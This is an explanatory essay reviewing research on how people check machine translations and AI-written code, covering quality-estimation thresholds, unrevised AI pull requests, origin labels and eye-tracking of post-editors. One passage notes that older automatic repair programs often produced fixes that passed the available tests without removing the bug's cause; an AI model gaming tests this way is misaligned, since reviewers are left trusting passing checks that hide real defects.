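Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. Researchers first wanted such scores for a different purpose. Guerberof Arenas describes work by Lucia Specia, published between 2009 and 2011, that aimed to save post-editors from wasting time on drafts too poor to correct. A company can also use a score at the other end of the scale and publish the best-rated segments without human review. (Some software marks individual suspect words as well, but that helps only if a reviewer sees the segment.)

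Suppose 100 of 1,000 segments contain one serious error each. The software passes 600 segments without review, including 20 of the faulty ones. A reviewer reads the other 400 and corrects 80% of the 80 errors there, leaving 16 uncorrected and 36 in the whole text. If the reviewer had read all 1,000 segments and corrected errors at the same rate, 20 would remain. The company has avoided 60% of the reading but left 16 more serious errors in the text.

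More careful reading can't fully make up for the errors in segments that go unchecked. Even a reviewer who found every error in the 400 segments would leave 20 errors in the text, the same number as an ordinary review of everything would leave.

A translation that has lost a "not" is still fluent, so it would pass if its score depended heavily on fluency. Before a company sets a threshold, it should test the scoring software on fluent translations that get the meaning wrong.

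### Pull requests merged without revision

In code, the corresponding risk is that someone merges a pull request without reading it. In *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds*, Lewis reports on a paper by researchers at Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology, accepted at the software research conference MSR 2026. They analysed 1,664 merged pull requests by AI agents in 197 open-source projects and found that 75% went through review without any revision. Lewis suspects that overloaded developers are approving code without really examining it.

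That may be happening, but a change may also go unrevised because the reviewer read the code, ran it and found nothing to fix, or because the developer rejected three earlier versions before opening the pull request. The sample also contains only merged requests, so it leaves out any that reviewers turned down. And Lewis gives no figure for requests written by people, many of which may also need no revision. Better signs of an unread change would be an approval within seconds of a long pull request being opened, or a merge without approval.

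Lewis also describes a Concordia University study of over 200,000 pieces of code in 201 open-source projects. Developers changed AI-written code 15.4% less often than human-written code, and 26.3% of their changes to it were bug fixes, compared with 23% for human code. Lewis infers that AI-written code contains more hidden bugs, but these figures imply nearly equal numbers of bug fixes for similar amounts of code. For every 100 changes to human code, 23 of them bug fixes, there would be about 85 changes to AI code, about 22 of them bug fixes. Neither number includes bugs that nobody has found yet.

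After a series of outages, some involving AI coding tools, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to Lewis. By contrast, Macroscope, which sells a code review tool, introduced a feature that determines whether a pull request can be merged without a human reviewer.

Lewis favours automation and points to compilers. Programmers in the 1950s inspected compiler output line by line until other checks made this unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler starts from a program that states exactly what the computer should do, whereas an AI agent and an automatic reviewer both have to guess at whatever the request leaves open.

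### When a check is worth its cost

A company can make this decision separately for each kind of text or code. Checking is worthwhile if

errors present × detection rate × average harm per error > cost of checking

If 1,000 words of exact matches contain 3 errors, and a translator who reads them for €25 (a quarter of the full rate of 10 cents per word) finds half of the errors, the client pays about €17 for each error removed. That is a lot to pay to fix an awkward phrase in an internal memo, but almost nothing to fix a wrong dose in a patient leaflet. If the segment will appear in ten more leaflets, the harm in the formula should include those leaflets too.

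The number of errors and the harm they cause both vary with the content. In the production setup that Nunziatini and Speroni tested, translators marked an average of 0.33 major or critical errors per segment in texts about medical devices and 0.09 in marketing texts. A company that uses one threshold for both will check too many marketing texts or too few medical ones. Similarly, a software project might let an agent merge corrections to its help pages but require a person to read every change to its billing code.

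The number of errors is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because nobody checks the text. Complaints are a poor guide, because customers seldom see the source text.

The company needs to check a random sample of the work it normally releases unchecked, including exact and in-context matches, high-scoring segments and automatically merged pull requests. The reviewer shouldn't pick the sample, because people tend to pick what looks suspicious, which would overstate the error rate. The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare errors. At 3 errors per 1,000 words, about one in five 500-word samples would contain none.

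The reviewer will miss some errors in the sample too. If a test with seeded errors shows that this reviewer finds half of them, the company should double the number of errors found in the sample before using it in the formula. When the reviewer finds an error in a stored translation, someone has to correct the translation memory as well as the document, or later jobs that reuse the translation will contain the same error.

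## Whether to tell reviewers that a machine made the work

A company that has someone review text or code must decide what to tell the reviewer about its origin. Programmers spend longer on code labelled as AI-generated, and in one small experiment those who knew a machine had written the code fixed more of its bugs. There is less evidence on translators, and some of it suggests the opposite. In both jobs, the label alone probably helps less than other information the company could supply with it, such as the prompt the developer typed.

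### More time on labelled code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations to review four short Python files as pull requests. An eye tracker recorded where on the screen they looked. Some passages carried a label saying that CodeForgeAI, a fictitious AI tool, had generated them. All the code came from two open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, to ensure that people had written it.

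Each participant saw two files with labels and two without. The researchers rotated the labels so that every passage had some readers who saw it labelled and some who didn't. Differences in how the two groups read a passage therefore came from the label, not the quality of the code.

The main measure was fixation time, the total time a reader's eyes rested on a passage. Participants fixated an estimated 39% longer on labelled passages, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 75%, before adjustments for the particular passage (0.33 on the model's logarithmic scale, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.56). Six lines with nested conditions took about 15 seconds without the label and 5 seconds more with it. For a complex passage of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made almost no difference to very short or simple passages.

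Khojah and colleagues call the extra review time concerning because AI systems can now produce very large pull requests. But at an extra 15 seconds per 25 lines, reviewing 500 lines would take five minutes longer, which is worthwhile if it prevents one serious bug.

The distance the eye jumped between fixations didn't change (0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants reviewed labelled code no more thoroughly than unlabelled code, although many participants said in interviews that they had. But jump length is a narrow measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a condition three times has checked it better than someone who reads it once, even if their eyes make the same short jumps. The extra fixation time may well include some rereading.

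The experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped, because the researchers didn't measure fault detection. They planted faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, in every file, but only to make the review realistic. They told participants that nobody would assess their performance.

It also doesn't show that the words "AI-generated" caused the effect. The label came with highlighting in the code editor and displayed a prompt, the instruction a developer had supposedly given to CodeForgeAI. Highlighting may draw reviewers' attention regardless of who wrote the code, and a prompt gives them something more to read and compare. It would have helped separate these causes to include a third version of each file, with the same passage highlighted as a named colleague's work and a description of the task in place of the prompt.

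### Whether informed programmers fix more bugs

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that it helps reviewers to know a machine wrote the code. The researchers gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects with code by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The code contained 12 known bugs, and participants had 20 minutes per project to find and repair them. In a zoo management program, for example, Copilot had given lions a feather colour instead of a fur colour. The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Both groups saw the same code and comments, which had served as Copilot's prompts, so the comparison is cleaner than the one in Khojah's experiment.

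The informed group fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs (about 6.9), and the other group fixed 44.6% (about 5.4). The informed participants did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also rated their own effort higher and fixated for an average of 254 seconds per project, compared with 207 for the other group. So the extra time that a label prompts may well be useful.

With 14 people in each group, the difference in bugs fixed is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). It may also have arisen because being told about Copilot reminded participants to ask it for help. They could use Copilot for the repairs, and the informed group did so nearly twice as often, although this difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.093). Twenty of the 28 participants had never used Copilot before. If the label worked mainly as a reminder, it would do little for programmers who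 already work with an AI assistant all day.

Eleven of the 14 uninformed participants said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI system had written the code. Programmers today would be quicker to suspect it, so a label should change their behaviour less. The participants also knew that their job was to repair the code, whereas a reviewer who opens a pull request that has passed its tests doesn't know whether it contains a bug.

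### Where the attention goes

Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, found that a machine label can change what reviewers look at without making them take longer. Ten students each reviewed six bug fixes for a program that draws charts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the fixes to a repair program called jGenProg and three to a human developer, whatever their real origin. Students spent about 350 seconds on a fix under either label. When a fix was attributed to jGenProg, they looked more at the tests and less at the code around the bug.

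This shift of attention to the tests could be good or bad. Repair programs of that period often produced fixes that passed the available tests without removing the cause of the bug. Checking which cases the tests leave out can help a reviewer catch such fixes, but a reviewer who stops once the tests pass is relying on the evidence these programs are best at producing. Eye movements alone can't show which of these the students were doing. Khojah and colleagues supplied no tests with their files, so their participants couldn't shift attention to them, but one software engineer said they would glance at the code for anything absurd and otherwise depend on the tests.

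The students' decisions hardly changed with the label. They accepted 60% of the fixes labeled as machine-made and 52% of those labeled as human-made, and judged 65% and 60% correctly, respectively. Each label had 30 reviews, so the gap in acceptance is two or three reviews.

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), students in a brain scanner accepted or rejected 60 small pull requests, which the researchers attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted 78.0% of the pull requests with a machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's photograph and 84.4% of those with a woman's.

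Huang and colleagues report that people were 4% less likely to accept code labelled as machine-written than code labelled as human-written. Most of that gap comes from the high acceptance rate for code labelled as written by women. The difference between the machine and man labels is 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance with roughly 570 decisions per label. Review times were the same for both, at 21.7 seconds, but each pull request stayed on the screen for only 25 seconds, so a label could not have added much time.

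The students' opinions showed more distrust than their decisions did. People had written all the pull requests, but in a questionnaire afterwards the students made 23 remarks that the ones attributed to a machine were worse, for example harder to read, and 8 that they were better.

### Translators under true and false labels

In translation, telling reviewers that a machine produced the draft usually changes their assignment too. They are asked to post-edit the draft, keeping as much of it as possible, rather than revise it.

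In *Post-editing human translations and revising machine translations* (2020), Joke Daems and Lieve Macken asked professional translators to revise a human translation or post-edit a machine translation, but gave some revisers a machine translation and some post-editors a human one. According to the summary in Li and Daems's *Does the perceived source of a translation* (2025), the translators made the most changes to machine translations that they believed were human, and those texts also improved the most. Revision quality was higher when the label was false than when it was true.

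This counts against the idea that a machine label makes people careful. One likely reason is that revisers didn't feel they had to keep the draft, so they corrected things that a post-editor would have let pass. If so, a client can get the same benefit without misleading reviewers by asking for the same standard whatever the draft's origin. The summary gives only the direction of these effects, so it's hard to say how much a client would gain or whether the additional changes took longer.

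Li and Daems also ran their own experiment with 16 master's students in China, who corrected two short English translations from Chinese. One was a news text and the other part of a literary essay. Each student had a human version of one text and a DeepL version of the other. The researchers matched the versions so that each had eight errors. They didn't say which was which, but asked the students to guess, and then scored the corrected texts:

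revision quality = (errors corrected − errors introduced) ÷ errors present

Serious errors count double. A score of 1 means the student corrected every error and added none, and a negative score means the text got worse.

| Text | Believed human | Believed machine |
|---|---|---|
| News, by DeepL | 0.29 (1 student) | 0.20 (7 students) |
| News, by a person | 0.20 (4 students) | 0.04 (4 students) |
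| Literary, by DeepL | 0.29 (2 students) | 0.30 (6 students) |
| Literary, by a person | 0.01 (8 students) | none |

Li and Daems suggest that students did better when they believed that a person had translated the news and a machine the literary text. The numbers are too small to support this. The higher score in the first row comes from one student, and the two scores in the third row are nearly equal. The students also formed their beliefs by reading the drafts, so those who guessed differently may have been better or worse readers. Only randomly assigned false labels, as in the 2020 experiment, can rule that out.

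The actual origin of the translation made a clearer difference. Students scored 0.30 on average with DeepL's literary translation and 0.01 with the human one, although both had the same number of errors. Li and Daems attribute this to DeepL's version having twice as many accuracy errors, which they consider easier to notice than fluency errors. That may hold for these students, who were correcting English as a second language and could compare it with a source in their own language. But it suggests that reviewers would gain more from knowing which kinds of error to look for than from knowing whether a machine produced the translation.

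The students in Li and Daems's study also changed many passages that had no errors. They did this most in the human news translation, so a machine label is not the only cause of needless edits. Li and Daems don't report how long the students took. None of these experiments showed that labels make translators faster or slower, though eye-tracking gives some idea of how post-editors spend their time.

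### How a label can mislead

A machine label can lead reviewers to look for machine errors, but they disagree about what those are. Twenty of Khojah's 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, and the other 12 said they didn't. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and its style to be poor, so they checked readability and consistency with the rest of the code. Those who trusted it less expected errors of logic, so they concentrated on those. The two groups can't both be right about the same tool, and a reviewer who expects the wrong errors will spend the extra time looking for them.

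Tang's participants had theories of this kind too. One trusted Copilot with blocks of similar code, believing that it tended to get them either all right or all wrong. Someone who acts on this will read only the first of twelve similar blocks and miss any that differs. Such rules of thumb also go out of date quickly, because they are based on whichever model the reviewer last used.

Some expectations about machine-made work are useful. A game developer told Khojah and colleagues that strangely complicated code from a coworker probably has a reason, whereas the same code from an AI system looks suspicious. A reviewer who doesn't know that an AI system wrote the code may wrongly assume that there was a reason for the complexity.

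Labels may also draw attention away from unlabelled code. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for a pull request with 10 errors in AI-written code and 5 in a colleague's code. Without labels, the reviewer finds half of each, 7.5 on average. If labels raise the detection rate to 60% for the AI's code and lower it to 30% for the colleague's, the reviewer finds 6 and 1.5, still 7.5 in total. Khojah and colleagues compared reading times only for passages that carried a label in one of the versions, so their results don't show whether the surrounding code got less attention.

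Finally, if a company requires labels on AI-written code, reviewers will take unlabelled code to be a person's work. A developer who forgets the label then misleads them more than if the rule didn't exist. It's also unclear how to label a function that an AI system wrote and a developer half rewrote. And where AI writes nearly everything, labels no longer help reviewers decide where to look.

### The prompt as a review document

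The prompt was a minor detail in Khojah's experiment, included mostly to make the label look real, but 14 of the 32 participants said they used it. Five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code met it, looking back and forth between the two. Seven treated it as documentation, typically reading it first to learn what the code was for. Two did both. Tang's participants also switched often between the code and the comments that had served as prompts.

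One of the labelled passages, a function for converting Celsius to Kelvin, shows why seeing the prompt can help. The prompt asked for a formula for an "interval". A temperature of 10 °C is 283.15 kelvins, but a difference of 10 degrees Celsius is also a difference of 10 kelvins, so the function has to return an interval unchanged. A reviewer who didn't know that the prompt asked for an interval could mistake this for a bug. The function's description also said that it converted to Fahrenheit, a mistake that is easier to notice with the prompt directly above it.

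Reading the prompt can also reveal a misunderstanding between the developer and the tool. One engineer found that the code didn't match the prompt and asked the pull request's author which was intended. Another reviewer commented that the prompt was unclear and that AI tends to make things up when that happens.

But the developer may have left part of the requirement out of the prompt. A reviewer who treats "add free delivery for large orders" as the requirement will approve code that charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros, even if the shop meant that order to qualify. Reading the prompt first may also make the code look right, because the reviewer already knows what it is supposed to do. As a precaution, reviewers can state the intended behaviour themselves, from the original business request, before they read the code.

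Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping prompts outside the code, where reviewers can open them if they want, and saving the whole conversation if there was more than one prompt. That is sensible for record-keeping, but few reviewers will read fifty messages between a developer and an AI agent. They would probably get more from a short note by the developer saying what the code should do, which open points the AI system settled by itself, and what has changed since the first request.

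### What to ask for in a labelling rule

According to Khojah and colleagues, software companies' AI policies often require people to verify AI-written code but don't say how. The study's participants knew that they should be extra careful but had to work out for themselves what that meant. They also disagreed about whether the developer who submitted the code or the reviewer was responsible for verifying it. A label that names only the tool doesn't settle this, so each may assume that the other has read the code closely.

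A more useful rule would require the developer to put their own name beside the tool's and to say which parts they have read and run. It should also require them to say who wrote the tests, so that the reviewer knows whether passing them is independent evidence that the code works. Khojah and colleagues would also limit how much AI-written code a developer may submit at once, and would have reviewers see it before it grows large and complex.

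The most useful details are different for translators. In the pilot study by Guerberof Arenas, translators left many errors in fuzzy matches that weren't marked as such. The label "fuzzy match" would have warned them that the source had changed, and the old source sentence, with the changed words marked, would have shown them where to look. With a machine translation, they need to know whether the system used the client's glossary, whether it processed the whole document or one sentence at a time, and whether anyone has checked the segment since.

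## Where post-editors look and what they change

Post-editors spend most of their time looking at the translation, and they look at the source much less than people who translate from scratch do. This can make accuracy errors particularly easy to miss, because a reviewer can usually confirm them only by comparing the two texts. But there is little evidence that post-editors who look at the source more find more errors. In the most direct test so far, students corrected about half of the errors whether they saw the source or the translation first.

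### Eye trackers and keystroke logs

An eye tracker uses a camera near the screen to estimate where a person is looking. The trackers in the studies described here did this between 50 and 1,000 times a second. The person first looks at a series of points in known positions so the software can calibrate its estimates. The software then groups the readings into fixations, which average 200–250 milliseconds in ordinary reading. Researchers add up the fixations on each text, or on a single word, to see how much attention it received.

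Eye-tracking researchers usually assume that readers look at a word for as long as they are processing it. The assumption is useful because rare, misspelt or unsuitable words do hold the eyes longer. But a long fixation doesn't show what the reader was thinking. A post-editor who stares at "consideration" in a contract may be checking that the translation has the legal sense, or may not know that the word has one. The extra time that programmers spent on code labelled as AI-generated is similarly ambiguous.

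A keystroke log records every key press and its time. Researchers treat long or frequent pauses between key presses as signs of mental effort, but first they have to decide how long a gap must be to count as a pause. *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research* (2026) addresses this question. *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019) cites conflicting findings on pauses, with post-editing involving less total pause time than translating from scratch in one study and more in another.

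A more basic weakness of keystroke logs as evidence about review is that they contain no typing for a segment accepted unchanged, whether the post-editor compared every word or only glanced at the first three. Logs can also mislead researchers about how a text was produced. When Jia and colleagues asked students to translate some texts from scratch, screen recordings showed that six students had pasted in a machine translation.

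Reading lacks clear boundaries like the pauses in typing, as Jakobsen (2016) notes in *Are gaze shifts a key to a translator's text segmentation?*, but an eye tracker can record when a translator's gaze moves between the source and the translation. These shifts are the closest visible sign that the translator is comparing the two, although a translator can look at the source without checking anything.

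### How much of the gaze goes to the source

For *The Process of Post-Editing* (Carl, Dragsted and colleagues, 2011), seven people post-edited Google's Danish translations of three short English news texts. The study compared these post-editors with people who had translated the same texts from scratch for an earlier experiment. The gaze figures are averages per text for six people in each group.

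| Task | Fixations on source | Fixations on translation | Time on source | Time on translation | Source's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 420 | 434 | 100.6 s | 163.4 s | 38% |
| Post-editing | 334 | 975 | 43.1 s | 247.2 s | 15% |

The post-editors looked at the source nearly as often as the translators (the difference was not significant), but each look lasted about half as long, 129 milliseconds compared with 239. Carl and colleagues think post-editors look at the source briefly to check the draft, while translators have to understand it more deeply to write their own version. That is plausible, so a smaller share of gaze on the source is not necessarily a sign of carelessness.

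The exact percentages may not be fully reliable. The two groups used different eye trackers, and 129 milliseconds is short for a reading fixation, so the equipment may account for part of the gap. None of the post-editors had post-edited before, and three had translated the same texts two years earlier.

Mesa-Lao (2014), in *Gaze Behaviour on Source Texts*, also found that people paid less attention to the source when post-editing than when translating. In *Translation Methods and Experience* (Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues, 2017), 13 professionals and 10 students translated four English newspaper passages into Dutch and post-edited four others. They made about 1.9 fewer fixations on the source per word when post-editing, or roughly 300 fewer over a 155-word passage.

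Professionals and students did not differ significantly in this respect. But students looked at the translation more often when post-editing than when translating, while professionals looked at it about equally often in both tasks. Professionals therefore seem to have put less effort into the source text without putting more into the translation.

### What post-editors change

The post-editors in the Danish experiment typed about 230 characters per text, compared with about 1,000 for the translators, and deleted slightly more (104 against 85). Their edits ranged from none to 136 per sentence. Evaluators who ranked the finished sentences did not tend to prefer those with more edits, although they often disagreed with one another. A company can't infer much about quality from the number of edits, because a sentence may have none either because the draft was good or because the post-editor overlooked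 its problems.

Daems and colleagues found no significant difference in total error weight between post-edited texts and texts translated from scratch, but word-sense errors were more common after post-editing, especially among students. These errors use the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, such as translating "bank" as a financial institution in a text about a river. Someone translating from scratch has to choose a meaning before writing, but a post-editor starts with a draft that already uses one and may not notice that there was a choice.

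However, the students made fewer other errors of meaning when post-editing than when translating, so the draft helped them with some parts of the source and misled them about others.

### Errors that take longer to deal with

In *Machine translation errors and the translation process*, Carl and Toledo Báez (2019) examined whether accuracy errors make post-editors spend longer on the source. They used recordings of 48 Chinese and 32 Spanish translation students who translated some of six short English texts and post-edited others. Eight professional translators marked the errors in the Spanish machine translations, and 16 of the Chinese students marked those in the Chinese machine translations. Each source word's score was the share of annotators who had marked an error in its translation.

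The Chinese draft of the headline "Killer nurse receives four life sentences" translated "sentences" with a word for grammatical sentences instead of prison sentences. All 16 annotators marked the word, and 15 classed it as an accuracy error.

Words with higher accuracy error scores took longer to post-edit, and participants spent longer looking at the corresponding source words. Fluency errors lengthened editing in Spanish but not significantly in Chinese, and did not significantly lengthen source reading in either language. Carl and Toledo Báez explain that a post-editor can repair a fluency error without consulting the source but has to check the source to repair an accuracy error.

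Some of the extra time post-editors spend on mistranslated source words probably reflects the difficulty of those words, rather than post-editors noticing an error and going back to the source. People translating from scratch also spent longer on the same words, though they had no draft to correct. Words that Google had mistranslated into Spanish even took longer to read for people translating into Danish or Japanese. These words tended to have many possible translations, which makes them difficult for both people and machines.

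The scores also give the most weight to obvious errors. An error that only one of eight annotators noticed scored 0.125, so the analysis is least informative about the hard-to-notice errors that matter most in good machine translation.

Which type of error takes the most effort to fix depends partly on how researchers measure effort. Correcting a sentence's word order may take many keystrokes but little thought, while a post-editor may search for a long time before replacing one misunderstood term with a few keystrokes.

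### Translators at the European Commission

Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019), in *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, studied professionals at the European Commission's translation service. They used output from the service's own neural system, so the material was closer to real work than a student exercise. They first compared the German machine translations of English documents with the post-edited versions and the revised versions that followed.

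Both groups most often had to correct word-choice errors, according to the companion abstract, *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing* (2019). When a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or the style in a sentence, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error there. The post-editor may have fixed the error only partly, or the sentence may have been difficult for everyone. With terms and style, the reviser may also have preferred another wording. In any case, a passage that a post-editor has changed still needs checking.

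In the eye-tracking experiment, 30 of the service's professionals post-edited 100 separate sentences. Some contained an error, such as a mistranslation, a wrong term or poor style, and others were error-free controls. Vardaro and colleagues measured how long the first fixation on a word lasted, along with later signs of effort, such as the total time spent on the word and the time spent rereading earlier words. A long first fixation suggests that something looked wrong immediately, and long rereading that the person had to work out what was wrong or how to fix it.

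Schaeffer (2022), in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, compared these professionals with 30 students who worked on the same materials (81 sentences, according to this paper). First fixations were longer on errors than on correct words. The size of this effect did not depend significantly on translation competence, which Schaeffer estimated from a questionnaire about training, experience and language use.

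Competence did affect what participants did next. Schaeffer measured the eye-key span, the time from the first look at an error to the first keystroke that helped correct it. Longer first fixations went with longer spans among more competent participants and shorter spans among less competent ones. Schaeffer suggests that when an error struck them strongly, the more competent translators stopped to reconsider, while the less competent acted at once. Even if that explanation is wrong, the difference between the groups shows that a long fixation is not a direct measure of care.

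The experiment can't show how many errors the Commission's translators miss. Schaeffer counted an error as recognised if the participant corrected it, but didn't report how often that happened. The eye-key span exists only for corrected errors. The researchers had also found the test errors by comparing machine translations with versions corrected by in-house post-editors, so errors that professionals usually overlook had little chance of being included.

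The format probably made the errors easier to find, too. Participants saw one sentence at a time, knew that a machine had translated it and had been told to correct any mistakes. A post-editor on page 40 of a directive has much more text to read, and can recognize some errors only by knowing what an earlier paragraph says.

### Drafts from language models

Most of the gaze studies used older translation systems, so their figures may not apply to current ones. The move from statistical to neural translation doesn't seem to have changed post-editors' behaviour much. *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing* (Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund, 2024) reported somewhat shorter fixations with neural output, but neither fixation length nor editing time differed significantly between the systems or between professionals and students.

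In *Reading to Translate or Translating to Read?*, Zhang, Yao and Li (2026) recorded the eye movements of 26 Chinese student translators as they post-edited drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o and translated from scratch. The students worked in both directions between English and Chinese, on texts of about 85 words.

Across translating and post-editing, these students looked at about 90% of the source words for at least 20 milliseconds. Even if they looked at every word when translating, they must have looked at roughly 80% when post-editing. But 20 milliseconds is too short to show that someone read a word properly, and a very short text in a laboratory encourages thoroughness. The figure also doesn't measure how the students divided their time, so it can't confirm or refute the 15% from 2011.

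Another result suggests that good drafts from language models still carry the same risk. Zhang and colleagues tested how well reading times matched two measures of surprisal, which is higher the less predictable a word is:

surprisal = −log(probability of the word, given its context)

One measure used only the preceding words in the same language, while the other came from a translation model that also used the source text. The first best explained how long participants looked at words in the translation.

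If post-editors slow down mainly at words that are unexpected in the translation itself, they will tend to miss errors that read naturally. For example, "within 30 days" in an English contract might be translated into natural French as "after 30 days." The French word for "after" would be very surprising to someone who has the English in mind, but not to someone who reads only the French.

This result fits the idea that post-editors take fluency as a sign of accuracy, but the evidence is indirect. The result covers the students' own translations as well as the GPT-4o drafts, and most of the words were presumably correct. The two measures also came from different models, so one may have performed better for reasons unrelated to how people read.

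### Whether looking at the source helps

*Source or Target First?* (Volkart, Girletti and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing this. In the study, 20 master's students in Geneva post-edited DeepL's French or Italian translation of an English news article of about 540 words. The editing platform showed either the source or the translation of each segment, and students had to click to see the other. Each student saw the source first in one half of the article and the translation first in the other half.

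When students saw the translation first, they waited an average of 57.8 seconds before opening the source. By then, most had started editing or looking things up, and some had edited the entire segment without checking it against the English. Judging by their reading speed and total editing time, a segment took them about two minutes, so they worked without the source for roughly half that time. When they saw the source first, they opened the translation after 4.2 seconds, about long enough to read the sentence once.

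Even so, students corrected 50.5% of the errors with the source first and 50.0% with the translation first. After adjusting for differences between students, the estimated difference was 1.2 percentage points (95% interval −4.7 to 7.3). With the source first, students also made about four more changes over the whole article to passages with no marked error.

The result is evidence against simply telling post-editors to read the source first. It isn't evidence against comparing the texts, because students in both conditions could see both texts before they finished a segment. Someone who reads the English for four seconds and then works on the French for two minutes may compare the two no more carefully than someone who starts with the French.

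Volkart and colleagues also counted all errors together, although reading the source should help mainly with accuracy errors. If half of the errors were accuracy errors and students caught ten percentage points more of them, the overall share caught would rise by only five points, which is within the interval.

Comparing post-editing with translation from scratch doesn't show whether looking at the source helps either. Daems's post-editors looked at the source less often than the translators, yet their texts were about as good. Jia and colleagues, who did not track gaze, also found post-edited neural translations as accurate as translations from scratch. But much of the draft that post-editors worked from was already correct. To measure the effect of looking at the source, researchers have to compare post-editors who work on the same draft.

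More contact with the source may help revisers. Volkart and colleagues cite an experiment in which revisers did better, particularly at correcting accuracy errors, when software read the source aloud. Listening lets a reviser keep the source in mind while looking at the translation. If this is why it helped, the time reviewers spend looking at the source is only a rough measure of how much they compare the two texts.

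Knowledge of the material may matter more than where post-editors look. Among Daems's professionals, those who spent more of their working time on general texts left fewer errors when post-editing newspaper articles (a correlation of −0.66), while years of experience made no clear difference. The correlation is uncertain because there were only 13 professionals, but it is plausible, since comparing the translation with the source is little help to someone who misunderstands the source, as Yamada's students did with "turned to NeXT".

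For a more direct test of the effect of looking at the source, researchers could seed accuracy errors and record whether each post-editor looked at the corresponding source words. A simple correlation between looking and correcting would still exaggerate the benefit, because people who already suspect an error are more likely to check the source. A better test would vary access to the source at random, for example by highlighting the matching source phrase for half of the participants, and count how many errors each group corrected.

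Such an experiment would also show why post-editors miss errors. If they never look at the relevant source words, a procedure that makes them read the source may help. If they look and still leave the error, they may need better knowledge of the language or subject, or clearer instructions about what to correct. Researchers would have to ask them whether they failed to notice the error or decided to leave it, because both can produce the same gaze record and an empty keystroke log.

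Companies can spot some segments that post-editors haven't fully read without using an eye tracker, if their translation software records when each segment is opened and confirmed. Reading a 20-word sentence at 240–300 words a minute takes four or five seconds, and reading its translation takes about as long. A post-editor who confirms the segment after four seconds has probably not read both. Even 30 seconds doesn't show that the post-editor read the source, because they may have spent all of that time on the translation.

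## How a fluent draft shapes the post-editor's version

Even post-editors who compare every sentence with its source tend to stay closer to the machine's wording than they would if they translated the text themselves. Researchers attribute this to priming, in which a text someone has just read influences the words and structures they then produce or accept. Post-edited texts often have a slightly smaller vocabulary and grammar closer to the source than texts translated from scratch, although some studies found no difference. These differences in style aren't errors, and they are only indirect evidence that post-editors also accept the draft's mistranslations.

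### From the draft to the final wording

Suppose an English travel guide contains the sentence "There are many castles in the region". Someone translating it into Italian from scratch could start with "ci sono", the closest equivalent of "there are". They could also write that the castles "si trovano" (lie) there, or that the region "è ricca di" (is rich in) castles. A post-editor working on the same sentence starts from a draft that begins with "ci sono".

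The draft supplies the words and sentence structure, and because the post-editor has just read them, they come to mind more easily than the alternatives. Since "ci sono" ("there are") is correct, the post-editor has no need to keep looking. People translating from scratch may also stop at the first acceptable wording, but that wording varies from one translator to another.

Laboratory experiments support the idea that recently read language comes to mind more easily. *Syntactic Variance and Priming Effects in Translation* (Bangalore, Behrens and colleagues, 2016) cites one in which people described pictures after encountering a sentence in another language. They were more likely to use a Chinese passive after an English one, and vice versa. The point at which a post-editor stops searching for alternatives is harder to observe, because a keystroke log doesn't record the ones they considered.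 Stopping early may also be deliberate, since clients usually ask post-editors to keep as much of the draft as they can.

### Evidence that drafts prime translators

For *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 48 freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. They all translated the same 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. For some sentences they started with an empty text box, and for the others with Google's translation, which they could edit or delete.

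The researchers then counted the edits needed to turn Google's version into each translator's. They did this for the unaided translations too, because any two good translations of a sentence have some words in common. In all three languages, translations by people who had seen Google's version were significantly closer to it than the unaided ones (p < 0.001). Green and colleagues don't give the average number of edits, so it's unclear how many words the draft influenced.

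The result shows that the draft affected the translation, but not that it made alternatives harder to think of. Translators who deliberately kept Google's wording to save time would have produced the same pattern. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing people the draft, removing it, and asking them to translate in an empty box.

Staying close to the draft didn't make the translations worse. Online raters compared versions of each sentence in pairs and ranked the post-edited ones higher in all three languages, though the evidence was weaker for German. The raters weren't necessarily language experts and saw one sentence at a time, so they couldn't have noticed a word repeated too often over several pages.

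*The role of syntactic variation in translation and post-editing* (Bangalore, Behrens and colleagues, 2015) examines the grammar of translations and post-edited versions of the same English texts in Danish, German, Spanish and Hindi. The researchers also had people copy the English for comparison. They annotated the type of clause, the verb's pattern of objects, and whether the verb was active or passive. When translating from scratch, people spent longer reading and typing where the translations varied more in structure, presumably because they had more options to choose from. The researchers found no such effect on source reading in post-editing, and they suggest that the draft had already primed a structure.

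The lack of a detectable effect is weak evidence, because post-editors spend less time on the source anyway. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) cites more direct evidence from the same study, where the post-edited texts varied less in syntax than the translations from scratch.

The 2016 work examined how the source itself primes translators. It covered 80 people translating from English into Danish, German or Spanish without a draft. The researchers measured how much the translators' sentence structures varied:

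entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

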